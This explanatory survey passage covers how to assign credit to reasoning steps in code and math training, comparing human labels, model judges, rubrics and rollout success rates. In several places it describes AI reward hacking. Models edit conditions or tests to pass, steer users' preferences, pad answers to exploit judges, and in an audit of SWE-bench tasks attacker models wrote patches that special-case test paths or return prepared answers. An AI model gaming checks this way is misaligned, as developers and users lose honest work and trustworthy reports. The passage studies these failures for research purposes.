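Huang and colleagues suggest that the same technique could assign credit to reasoning steps if there were a way to score each one. No such score is available, because a computer cannot run a step like "extending the window can only raise the sum" by itself, as it can a test.

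### From a faulty line to a faulty thought

When a model reasons before it writes code, training also has to correct the sentence in its reasoning that caused the fault. In *CodePRM*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) identify the gap between thoughts and code as an obstacle to building process reward models for programming.

In the window solution, the faulty lines are the ones that drop numbers from the left, and they follow step 3 faithfully. If a developer extended EGCA to the whole solution and it located these lines, their tokens would receive all the blame. The false claim in step 3 would receive zero advantage because it is outside the chosen block. The policy would learn not to write those lines after making the claim, but the update would not directly discourage the claim.

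Lin and colleagues also tested a debugging method that shows a model the values of variables during a run and asks it to fix the program. On hard problems, the model often changed only a condition to make the public tests pass and left the underlying logic unchanged. A model could similarly get the window program to pass its tests by adding a special case for lists that start with a large number followed by a negative number.

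Methods that start from a failure also cannot examine programs that pass, including those with flawed reasoning that Zhang and colleagues counted.

Execution can expose a false thought if someone first turns the thought into code. Step 3 implies that the sum never falls when the program adds a number to the window. A developer can check this after every addition with an assertion, a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false. On [5, -4, 1], the assertion fails when the program adds -4. It also fails on [1, -1] with k = 5, where the window program returns the correct answer, so it can reveal a false claim even when the test passes. It will never fail if all the tests use positive numbers. To write the assertion, a person or a model must first read step 3 and recognize what it assumes.

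## The case for having a person or a model read each step

Supporters of the fourth approach argue that whether a step is right depends on its content, so success rates and program runs cannot replace reading the step. For example, the claim in step 3 of the window solution is false no matter how often a completer recovers from it or which line of code later goes wrong.

### Right answers with wrong steps

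The first to read each step were people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and *trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. They measured the two separately because a developer can easily filter out wrong answers, but that filter doesn't catch wrong steps that lead to a right answer.

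Annotators compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained false information, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. Step 3 of the window solution meets the first condition. Whether step 2 meets the second condition depends on whether the annotator thinks of the repair that keeps two pointers but moves them over running totals.

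The table gives the main results in percent. In each case the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training | Choice among solutions | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 12.4 | 16.6 |
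| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 3.5 | 14.1 |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, and it needed only a few tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds. But the solutions that reached those answers contained far more wrong steps.

The trace error rates are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The figure of 19.8% would be 7.9% if a step counted as wrong only when both annotators objected, and 31.7% if one objection was enough. Annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time on the solutions used to train the process reward model, which came from problems the model usually got wrong. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.915. They were much less reliable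 when judging whether the reasoning behind a right answer was entirely correct, where an automatic check of the answer can't help, and kappa was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer usually comes with a clear mistake, while a flaw behind a right answer can be subtle.

### PRM800K and the choice of baseline

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected human labels on a much larger scale at OpenAI. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Labelers chose among three labels:

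- A *neutral* step is correct, reasonable in context, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify.
- A *positive* step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- A *negative* step is any other step.

For most of the dataset, labelers stopped at the first negative step. In the window solution, they would probably mark the restatement of the task neutral and the false claim in step 3 negative. Because they would stop there, the correct bookkeeping in step 4 would get no label, whereas hard labels from rollouts mark it as bad.

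The researchers mainly showed labelers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so each contained a mistake that the model had missed. In a smaller simulation, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones. But only 14% of the labeled solutions ended in a correct answer, so PRM800K contains relatively few examples of a right answer with wrong reasoning.

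Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model based on GPT-4. It scored each solution by the probability that every step was correct, computed as the product of the step scores. Choosing among many solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. It beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

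The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of step labels. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which the large process reward model stood in for human labelers. They labeled the same solutions in three ways:

1. The large model marked each step up to the first mistake.
2. The large model marked the whole solution as right or wrong, judging by its steps.
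3. An automatic check compared the final answer with the correct one.

In "Let's Verify Step by Step", Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on three kinds of label: a large model's judgment of each step, the same model's judgment of the whole solution, and an automatic check of the final answer. The reward models trained on step labels chose solutions best, and those trained on whole-solution judgments did better than those trained on the answer check. Lightman and colleagues say it is unclear which of the last two is the fair baseline for outcome supervision. The answer check accepts right answers with wrong reasoning, and they think the MATH dataset exaggerates this weakness. They prefer the whole-solution judgments as the baseline but leave the decision to readers.

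For a developer who can only run tests, the third baseline is closer to the real alternative, because a test run also accepts flawed reasoning behind a passing program. The second baseline already requires someone to read the steps, but comparing it with the first shows what locating the mistake adds to a careful verdict on the whole solution.

These experiments show that step labels produce a better judge of finished mathematical solutions. None of them trained the model that wrote the solutions, so they don't show that step labels would improve that model.

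### The safety argument

Supporters also value step labels because they influence how a model reaches its results. Ought, a research organization, made this argument for "process-based" systems and credited the newer ideas mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Lightman and colleagues call process supervision inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. An outcome reward uses the result as a proxy for good behavior and doesn't constrain how the model gets there, so a model may learn to exploit cases where good results don't reflect good behavior.

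Suppose an agent must make failing tests pass. It can fix the program or edit the tests, and it gets the same outcome reward either way. A person who scores each action would reject the change to the tests.

Uesato and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents that interfere with their own feedback. If an agent's reward is the user's satisfaction at the end, it can increase its reward by steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action on its merits, the later change in preferences does not raise the reward for the action that caused it. The agent could still manipulate the user, but training would not encourage it to.

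This protection depends on keeping later results out of the step's score. Uesato and colleagues point out that someone who rates intermediate steps may simply be deferring to their outcomes, which would make the feedback outcome-based. Monte Carlo scores also depend on outcomes, since they measure the share of rollouts that pass the tests. Editing the tests raises that share, so the score would reward a step that does so.

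Whoever reads the steps also has to understand the work. In Uesato and colleagues' example of chip design, a developer can train a system on measurements of power use and area without knowing how to lay out a chip, but needs an expert to judge each design decision. Safer methods also often reduce performance. Lightman and colleagues found that step labels instead improved results in mathematics, but they say it is unknown how far this extends to other fields.

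The main objection is that training pressure on written reasoning may make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns of this but acknowledges that process supervision could also make reasoning safer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that the loss of faithfulness is not inevitable.

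### Judges that write before they score

Human labels are expensive, so most recent work uses models to read the steps. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) distinguishes discriminative judges, which score each step directly, from generative ones, which can write out an assessment before scoring.

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative judge for mathematics. The judge reads the problem, the steps so far and its own earlier notes. For each new step, it writes an analysis and a short program that checks the step, reads the program's output, and answers Yes or No. The step's score is the probability of Yes. The judge does not receive the correct answer.

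The researchers trained it on 23,000 examples from MATH, keeping a solution only if two sources agreed on all of its labels. One source was a larger model's written verdict. The other compared success rates before and after each step, and counted the step as good if the rate stayed at 80% or more of its previous level. About half of the data failed the agreement test. In the earlier rollout table, step 2 of the window solution lowers the rate from 6/8 to 4/8, or 67% of its previous level, so the second source would count it as bad although its hard label is good.

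Zhao and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter judges on the error-finding benchmark ProcessBench. Where a judge wrote something before its verdict, the score combines eight attempts.

| What the judge writes before its verdict | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code that nobody runs | 64.2 |
| Code, with its output | 69.6 |
| An analysis in words | 78.8 |
| An analysis and code, with its output | 80.5 |

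Most of the improvement came from the written analysis. Running the code added 5.4 points for a judge that wrote only code, but 0.6 for one that also wrote an analysis.

Unlike a bare score, a written assessment can also help repair a solution. When two models used the judge's comments to revise their answers to mathematics problems, their average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 51.5% in three rounds. When they criticized their own work instead, it reached only 46.1%.

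Zhao and colleagues left programming to future work, but the method has an obvious use there. A judge could itself write checks like the assertion for step 3 of the window solution and choose the lists to run them on.

### A critic that reads the test results

For programs, a judge can read the results of a test run along with the reasoning. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Through Execution*, proposed Outcome-Refining Process Supervision, in which one language model both writes programs and critiques them, without further training. Each "step" is a complete attempt, with reasoning about what to change and a full program. The method runs the program on tests and measures its speed and complexity. The model then reads the reasoning, the code and the measurements, writes a critique and gives a score. A search ranks the attempts by a weighted sum of this score and the measurements,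 and continues from the best ones.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on LBPP, a set of 162 difficult programming problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its own tests. With the method, the model solved 59.9% of the problems, compared with 40.1% when it reasoned and answered once and 53.1% when tests were used to pick the best of several programs. Withholding the test results from the search lowered the score to 43.8%, and leaving out the written reasoning lowered it to 55.6%.

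The researchers also had the model score each line of its reasoning, as is usual in mathematics, and the share of problems solved fell by 21.6 points to 38.3%. They conclude that a single line is part of an unfinished thought and gives a judge too little information. But the model also appears to have scored the lines before any program had run. Withholding the test results alone lowered the share by 16.1 points, so the lack of results could explain most of the drop. The experiment does not show whether line scores would still be worse if the judge had the test results.

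Reward models trained on step labels did poorly too. With 100 model calls per problem, one trained on 13,644 labels from GPT-4o solved 35.8% of the problems and one trained on human-checked steps solved 42.0%, compared with 64.2% for the full method. The human-checked set had only 836 steps, about a thousandth of PRM800K, so this is weak evidence against human labels. Three of the researchers spent 12 hours each producing that set, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.44, which suggests that even people who work in the field often disagree about whether a step of programming reasoning is sound.

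### Rubrics that assign credit to steps

A rubric makes the judge's task easier by listing what to look for. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had GPT-5 solve each training problem several times, sorted the solutions into correct and incorrect, and asked it to use the differences to write a checklist of recommended steps, pitfalls and optional insights. During training, a smaller model reads the problem, the checklist, the policy's solution and its final answer. For each checklist item, it outputs whether the item applies and which step it concerns.

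Each recommended step or insight that the judge finds adds to the score of the step concerned, and each pitfall subtracts from it. The method then compares step k of solution i with step k of the other solutions in the group:

$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage, computed from the reward r_i and the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the second term, d_{k,i} is the step's rubric score, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for step k. If all solutions score the same on a step, the second term is zero.

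Suppose the rubric for the eight solutions to the block problem in the GRPO example has one pitfall, worth -1, for assuming that the numbers are positive. The judge finds this mistake at step 3 of the four window solutions and of the solution that passes despite a false remark. It gives step 3 of the other three a score of 0. The tokens of step 3 then receive the following advantages.

| Solution | Number | GRPO | Rubric | Total |
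|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, passes | 1 | +1.73 | +1.29 | +3.02 |
| False remark, passes | 1 | +1.73 | -0.77 | +0.96 |
| The window solution | 4 | -0.58 | -0.77 | -1.35 |
| Sound reasoning, missing import | 2 | -0.58 | +1.29 | +0.71 |

The sound step in the two solutions with a missing import now becomes more likely, even though their programs failed. The false remark still becomes more likely too, because the reward for passing outweighs the rubric penalty.

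Xie and colleagues developed the method for mathematics, then used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 12,000 programming problems and tested the model on four benchmarks. They compared the method with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only final results, and with a method that combines all the rubric items into one score for the whole solution. The figures are pass rates in percent.

| Training | LiveCodeBench v6 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | TACO problem set |
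|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.93 | 80.49 | 68.78 | 12.59 |
| Final results only (DAPO) | 40.07 | 87.80 | 77.25 | 30.69 |
| Rubric score for the whole solution | 40.93 | 87.80 | 75.13 | 29.52 |
| Rubric scores for each step | 41.93 | 87.98 | 76.60 | 30.72 |

Assigning rubric scores to steps rather than whole solutions improved results by 0.18 to 1.47 points. Both methods used the same rubrics and judge, so the comparison isolates the effect of where credit is placed. The advantage over training on final results alone was much less consistent, with a gain of 1.86 points on LiveCodeBench, almost none on HumanEval+ and TACO, and a loss of 0.65 points on MBPP+. In mathematics, the same model's average gain over whole-solution rubrics was larger, at 3.57 points.

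### What a judge gets wrong

A model that overlooked negative numbers when it wrote step 3 may overlook them again when it reads the step. The risk is greatest in Yu and colleagues' method, where the same model writes the program, the tests and the critique. If none of its tests contains a negative number, the window program passes and the results give the critic no evidence of an error. The method solved 59.9% of problems with the model's own tests and 77.8% with the benchmark's. Better feedback probably explains some of the increase, but the benchmark presumably used the same tests to grade the answers, which would favor the method.

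Using a different model as the judge reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because language models learn from similar text. The claim in step 3 is true in the many versions of the problem that allow only positive numbers, so a judge may well have been trained on correct solutions that include it.

Rubrics offer some protection, since their lists of pitfalls can include misconceptions that lead to wrong answers. But in programming, a solution counts as correct if it passes the tests. If the tests contain no negative numbers, the window solution will count as correct, and its reasoning may be listed in the rubric as recommended.

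Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments is unlikely to correct most such mistakes. In mathematics, Xie and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of rubric items, and on which step was concerned 80.7% of the time. When it assessed the same solutions again, it agreed with itself on 98.3% of items, so it would probably repeat most of its errors.

The policy can also learn to exploit the judge. With whole-solution rubrics, the average number of self-correcting phrases per answer on a mathematics competition rose from 0.9 before training to 25.4, and many answers never reached a conclusion. With step scores, the average was 14.8. When Xie and colleagues stopped comparing step scores across solutions, the policy put all of its reasoning into a single step, which received all the credit. Its average accuracy in mathematics fell from 72.5% to 56.8%.

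A judge who knows the result may also infer the quality of the steps from it, which is harder to notice. Lightman and colleagues gave labelers the correct final answer because it helped them notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld full solutions to avoid favoring one method. Xie and colleagues' judge reads the policy's final answer, and the rubric items often contain the correct values. The judge found 74.2% of the recommended steps in correct solutions and 24.7% in incorrect ones. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores measure the quality of reasoning, but a judge that guessed from the answer would produce the same pattern.

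A judge that only repeats the known test result for each step adds no information about the steps. It would approve the false claim in step 3 whenever the window program passed, and find fault with sound reasoning whenever a forgotten import made the program fail. A developer could check for this by showing a judge the same steps with opposite test results and seeing whether its verdicts change.

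## Whether a step's success rate shows that the step is correct

A step's success rate, like a judge's verdict, can be wrong. Papers that use Monte Carlo labels, such as *MATH-SHEPHERD*, treat the success rate as the label itself. Dai and colleagues apply the same idea to code. They call a prefix correct if any of 20 completions passes all the tests, and otherwise treat it as containing "unrecoverable errors".

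Critics reply that a step's success rate does not measure whether the step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process reward models, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict whether a solution will succeed from that step. A step's correctness is fixed once the step is written. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the label should therefore not depend on which model finishes the solution.

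In practice, a step's label does change with the completer. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) compared the labels that two completers of similar size gave to the steps of 1,000 mathematics solutions. The two gave the same hard label to only 79% of the steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions. Part of this disagreement is chance, because even a single completer can give the same step different labels on separate runs. If it succeeds from a prefix 10% of the time, two separate batches of eight rollouts will produce different hard labels 49% of the time.

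A step's success rate may be enough for a developer who only wants more programs to pass. The dispute over whether it shows correctness matters when someone treats a low rate as evidence of a mistake, or a high rate as evidence that the step is sound.

### Sound steps with low success rates

A sound step scores low if the completer cannot manage the rest of the problem. In the earlier example, comparing running totals was a correct plan for the block problem, but the completer produced a passing program from it only one time in eight. With eight rollouts, there is a 34% chance that all fail, which gives the plan a hard label of 0.

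If a step's true success rate is p and the developer samples N rollouts, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 0 is (1 - p)^N.

| True success rate | All 8 rollouts fail | All 20 rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 0.10 | 43% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 82% |

The 20 completions that Dai and colleagues use improve on the usual eight, but not on the hardest problems. To have less than a 5% risk that every completion fails, a developer needs 29 completions at a success rate of 0.10 and 299 at 0.01.

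Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing result but are imprecise. Their standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

which is about 0.18 when p = 0.5 and N = 8. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts. Advantages are noisier still, since they subtract one estimate from another. In the rollout table for the window solution, the success rate fell from 6/8 to 4/8 when the model chose the window. The standard error of that difference is about 0.23, so the apparent drop of 0.25 could easily be chance.

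In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether difficulty explains these errors. They had four completers label every step of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, where people had marked the first wrong step, using eight rollouts per step. They also had each completer attempt each problem 16 times from the beginning and recorded the share of correct answers. Most of the labels that placed the first error too early came from completers that seldom solved the problem from the beginning.

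Ding and colleagues correct a step's soft label by dividing it by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, with a maximum of 1. If a completer solves a problem 20% of the time and still succeeds 20% of the time after a step, the label rises from 0.2 to 1. If the rate after the step falls to 5%, the label is 0.25. They also leave out problems that the completer rarely solves, and use soft labels for the steps just before the apparent error. Together, these changes raised a scorer's result on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1.

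Completions from a sound step can fail in more ways in programming, because the completer has to write working code as well as reason correctly, and a forgotten import is enough to make every test fail.

### Wrong steps that the completer repairs or ignores

A completer can also produce a correct program after a wrong step. After the false claim in step 3 of the window solution, it might write that the list may contain negative numbers and compare running totals instead. If only one rollout in eight succeeds this way, the hard label for step 3 is 1 and the soft label is 0.125.

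The sound but difficult plan in the last section also had a success rate of 0.125. More rollouts would measure both rates more precisely but would never distinguish the sound plan from the false claim.

A stronger completer is more likely to reach a correct answer from a wrong step. Ding and colleagues found that a capable mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, tended to mark the first error too late on problems that it usually solved, because it could recover from the actual mistake and failed only after more mistakes had accumulated. The step it marked was usually close to the actual first error. Weak completers can fail even after a correct step, so a developer who switches to a stronger one may see fewer correct steps marked wrong but more wrong steps marked correct.

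Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels on the test portion of PRM800K. They tried seven completers of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps. Larger completers did little better. The specialized mathematics models scored about the same at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the general models improved by only two points between 7 and 32 billion. This is well below the 86% agreement that *MATH-SHEPHERD* found on easier problems.

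To avoid crediting steps whose mistakes a rollout later repaired, Xie and colleagues had a language model check whether each successful rollout explicitly corrected the step. If it did, they counted the rollout as a failure for that step. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%. A scorer trained on labels corrected by a smaller judge scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.4 for one trained on uncorrected labels. The score rose to 57.4 when the researchers also let the scorer revise labels that differed strongly from its own predictions.

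In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The scorer trained on uncorrected labels gave this step 0.89, and the one trained on corrected labels gave it 0.43. A model corrects the labels by reading the text, so the corrected labels are no longer pure success rates.

Repairs are likely to become more common because recent reasoning models often check earlier claims, withdraw them and try another method, whereas older models tended to continue from a mistake. A finished solution may therefore contain both a mistake and its correction. Yang and colleagues tested three process reward models on two sets of mathematics solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the solutions contained mistakes that were later corrected. The table gives the share of solutions that each reward model classified correctly.

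| Reward model | Every step correct | Mistakes later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that stops at the first error or treats everything after it as wrong. They propose that a judge reading the steps mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. They applied these rules to about a million steps and also labeled the same solutions with rollouts. When reward models trained on each set of labels chose among 64 candidate solutions, the one trained on the judge's labels picked a correct answer 78.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on rollout labels.

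A line of code is harder to retract than a sentence. If a prefix already contains the loop that drops numbers from the left, the completer cannot delete it. Dai and colleagues label lines of code, so repaired mistakes should distort their labels less than labels for written reasoning. But a completer can sometimes work around a bad line. In Python, it can define a second function with the same name, which replaces the first, and solve the problem there. The advantage of code is plausible, but confirming it would require counting how often completers find such workarounds.

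A wrong step can also be harmless even if no later step corrects it. For example, after the false remark that all numbers in the block problem are positive, a completer may still check every block. If it usually does, the remark may not lower the success rate.

*StepCodeReasoner* (2026) provides evidence that a model can reach a correct result through incorrect steps, using a task where a computer can check the steps exactly. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained only on final results, had to predict the outputs of short programs and the intermediate values of their variables. It predicted 85.6% of the outputs correctly but only 63.5% of the intermediate values. Even if every intermediate value was wrong whenever the output was wrong, those programs would account for only 14.4 of the 36.5 percentage points of error. The remaining 22.1 points must come from programs whose output the model predicted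 correctly, assuming that the programs have similar numbers of checked values.

### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

In programming, a rollout succeeds if the program passes the tests, which may be inadequate. If none of the tests for the block problem contains a negative number, every rollout that follows the false claim in step 3 can pass. The soft label then approaches 1, and extra rollouts only make the label look more certain.

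MBPP shows the limits of Dai and colleagues' view that incorrect code is unlikely to pass all the tests. It has an average of 3.1 tests per problem. In 2023, the EvalPlus project released an extended version with an average of 105.4, and many programs that pass the original tests fail the additional ones.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems to see what the original, weaker tests reward. During training, 2,821 programs passed these tests but failed the additional ones. An audit confirmed that 47.6% of these programs were genuinely wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). Some of the others failed because the additional tests were faulty. For two other small models, the shares of genuinely wrong programs were 45% and 63%.

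Zhang stresses that these errors are systematic. A weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so a step that leads to that program keeps receiving credit. Repeated attempts would average out random errors in the test results, but not these. A developer can find many of the affected problems in advance. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. These counts predicted where wrongly rewarded programs would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

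Models trained with the weak tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on held-out problems than models trained with the stronger tests, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. The wrong programs were mostly of kinds the model already wrote before training, and they did not become more common over 400 training steps. Weak tests may therefore do limited harm to training at this scale, even though they give false information about particular reasoning steps.

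Hard labels make the problem worse because a single false pass is enough to give a wrong prefix a label of 1. If 5% of the completions from a wrong prefix are wrong programs that happen to pass, sampling 20 completions gives the prefix a 64% chance of that label. Even if Dai and colleagues are right that an individual wrong program rarely passes, their labels could be wrong quite often.

The tests for real software also have gaps. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix reported problems in open-source projects. An attacking model tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over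 three runs was 57.8%. Because the models were trying to cheat, these figures show how much cheating the tests allow rather than how often it happens.

Rajan also examined ordinary training data, in which agents had tried to solve their tasks. The dataset's creators had kept an agent's work only if its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different result on a case the task described. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in formatting. A reviewing model judged 60 patches (6.9%) to be wrong fixes, and other combinations of model reviews gave shares between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person checked these judgments. The same method gave a share of 5.4% in a second dataset.

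Some of the wrong fixes exploited the tests. One contained a special case for the exact path the test checked. Another detected the random seeds the tests used and returned answers from a prepared table. Monte Carlo labels would credit the steps that led to these patches.

Better tests can reduce this error. Ye and colleagues added tests to MBPP for this reason when they labeled altered programs. But a large set of tests may still lack variety. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a training set with about 100 generated tests per problem that were too similar, and replaces them with about 200 that are more varied.

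New tests can also reject correct programs. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), additional tests reduced the pass rate of wrong programs from 20.3% to 3.0%, but they also reduced the pass rate of correct programs from 100% to 80.5%. On other problems, some generated tests used inputs that the task did not allow, or were so large that correct programs ran out of time. In Rajan's study, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the reference fix. A developer who adds such tests without checking them against known correct programs will lower the success rates of sound steps.

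### Success rates, a model judge and people compared

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models for mathematics on different kinds of step labels. They labeled their own 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a 72-billion-parameter judge, and took human labels from PRM800K. The table gives each model's score for finding the first error on ProcessBench and its accuracy at choosing among eight solutions.

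| Source of the labels | Samples | Finding errors | Choosing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*MATH-SHEPHERD* data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even though there were far fewer of them. They came from different solutions than the other labels, so the fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, where the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher than the rollouts. For choosing solutions, the order of the last three rows is reversed, but the differences are small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2, higher than all three.

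This reversal is expected if a success rate measures value. Choosing solutions well depends on predicting which answers are correct, while scoring well on ProcessBench depends on identifying wrong steps. The difficulty of the problems also mattered, because rollouts work best where the completer can reliably finish a sound solution. On GSM8K's school problems, the Qwen rollouts gave the best score for finding errors, at 74.0, compared with 60.9 for the judge's labels. On Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems, they scored 19.8, compared with 36.1 for the judge and 44.3 for people.

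The clearest failures occurred on solutions with a correct answer but a wrong step. The Qwen researchers' model trained on *MATH-SHEPHERD* data found the error in only 3.8% of these cases, while the model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%, averaged over four sets of problems. Such errors are especially hard to find from success rates because the solution succeeded despite them.

To combine the two automatic methods, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on the position of the first error. About 40% of the samples passed this *consensus filter*. A model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The filter reduced a larger collection from 3 million samples to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on these scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and detected 53.9% of the wrong steps in solutions with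 correct answers.

The 53.9% suggests that a model can still generalize to cases where success and correctness differ, even though the filter removes them from the data it learns from. But the filter cannot remove a mistake that both methods make, as when neither the tests nor the judge checks negative numbers.

The researchers tried different thresholds for turning eight rollouts into a label. Counting a step as correct if any rollout succeeded worked best, and stricter thresholds made the reward model worse at both tasks. This fits the arithmetic for difficult problems, where a strict threshold rejects many sound steps. After filtering, hard labels were clearly better than soft ones, presumably because the judge had already removed many of the wrong steps that a lucky rollout would have marked as correct.

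### Labels for reasoning about bugs

Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a consensus filter to reasoning about code in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*. Their models receive a programming problem and a wrong program, and have to write a test that exposes the bug. The test must contain an input on which the program fails and the correct output for that input. For the window program, a test with the list [5, -4, 1], k = 2 and an expected output of 3 would succeed. If the expected output were 2, the input would still trigger the bug, but the test would be unsuccessful because 2 is not the correct output.

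The reasoning has three steps: analyze the bug, design a test, and predict the output. After each step, a 32-billion-parameter model writes eight completions. The researchers use *GenPRM*'s rule with a higher threshold. They label a step positive if the success rate after it is at least 90% of the rate before it. For the first step, and for any step that follows a success rate of zero, at least half of the completions must succeed instead.

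With eight completions, a step meets the 90% threshold only if the number of successes does not fall at all. This makes the labels sensitive to chance. If the true success rate is 0.5 both before and after a step, the second batch of eight will still contain fewer successes than the first about 40% of the time, and the harmless step will get a negative label.

Gan and colleagues therefore had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge every step, and kept only the solutions where it agreed with the rollouts on all three steps. This left 23,100 of 55,200 solutions, or 42%. If disagreements were independent from step to step, the two methods would have agreed on about 75% of steps.

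They trained a process reward model on the remaining labels and tested it on 450 steps from 150 separate examples. Reviewers had checked the existing labels for these steps and corrected 46. The reward model matched the corrected labels 77.1% of the time. Its precision and recall imply that always answering "positive" would have matched about 57%. The reward model therefore learned something about the steps, but it still misjudged more than one in five. The reviewers may also have missed some errors, because they started from existing labels instead of judging each step afresh.

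Even so, the step scores seemed to help training. On 437 tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote a fully successful test 25.2% of the time after ordinary GRPO and 27.7% after training with separate credit for each step, a difference of 11 tasks. The gain depended on counting the step scores only when the finished test succeeded. When Gan and colleagues also applied them to failed tests, success fell to 23.3%, and the model sometimes kept the required headings but wrote almost nothing under them.

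This study is the closest of these to the block problem because it checks labels for written reasoning about programs. But the steps lead to tests rather than finished programs. Also, the 77.1% is for a reward model trained on filtered labels, so it does not show how often the original success rates matched human judgment.

### An experiment that could settle the question for code

A direct experiment would start with both passing and failing solutions to programming problems of varied difficulty. At least two programmers would label every step as sound or wrong without seeing the test results. Two completers of different strength would then write 64 rollouts from each prefix. A sound prefix with a success rate of 0.1 would have only about a 0.1% chance of failing in all 64, so sampling error could no longer explain much of the disagreement between the labels and the success rates.

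The researchers would run every program on the original tests and on a stronger set that several known correct programs pass. They would also check whether each successful rollout had retracted the step or worked around it. Doing this separately for sentences of reasoning and lines of code would test whether code fixed in place leaves less room for repairs than reasoning does.

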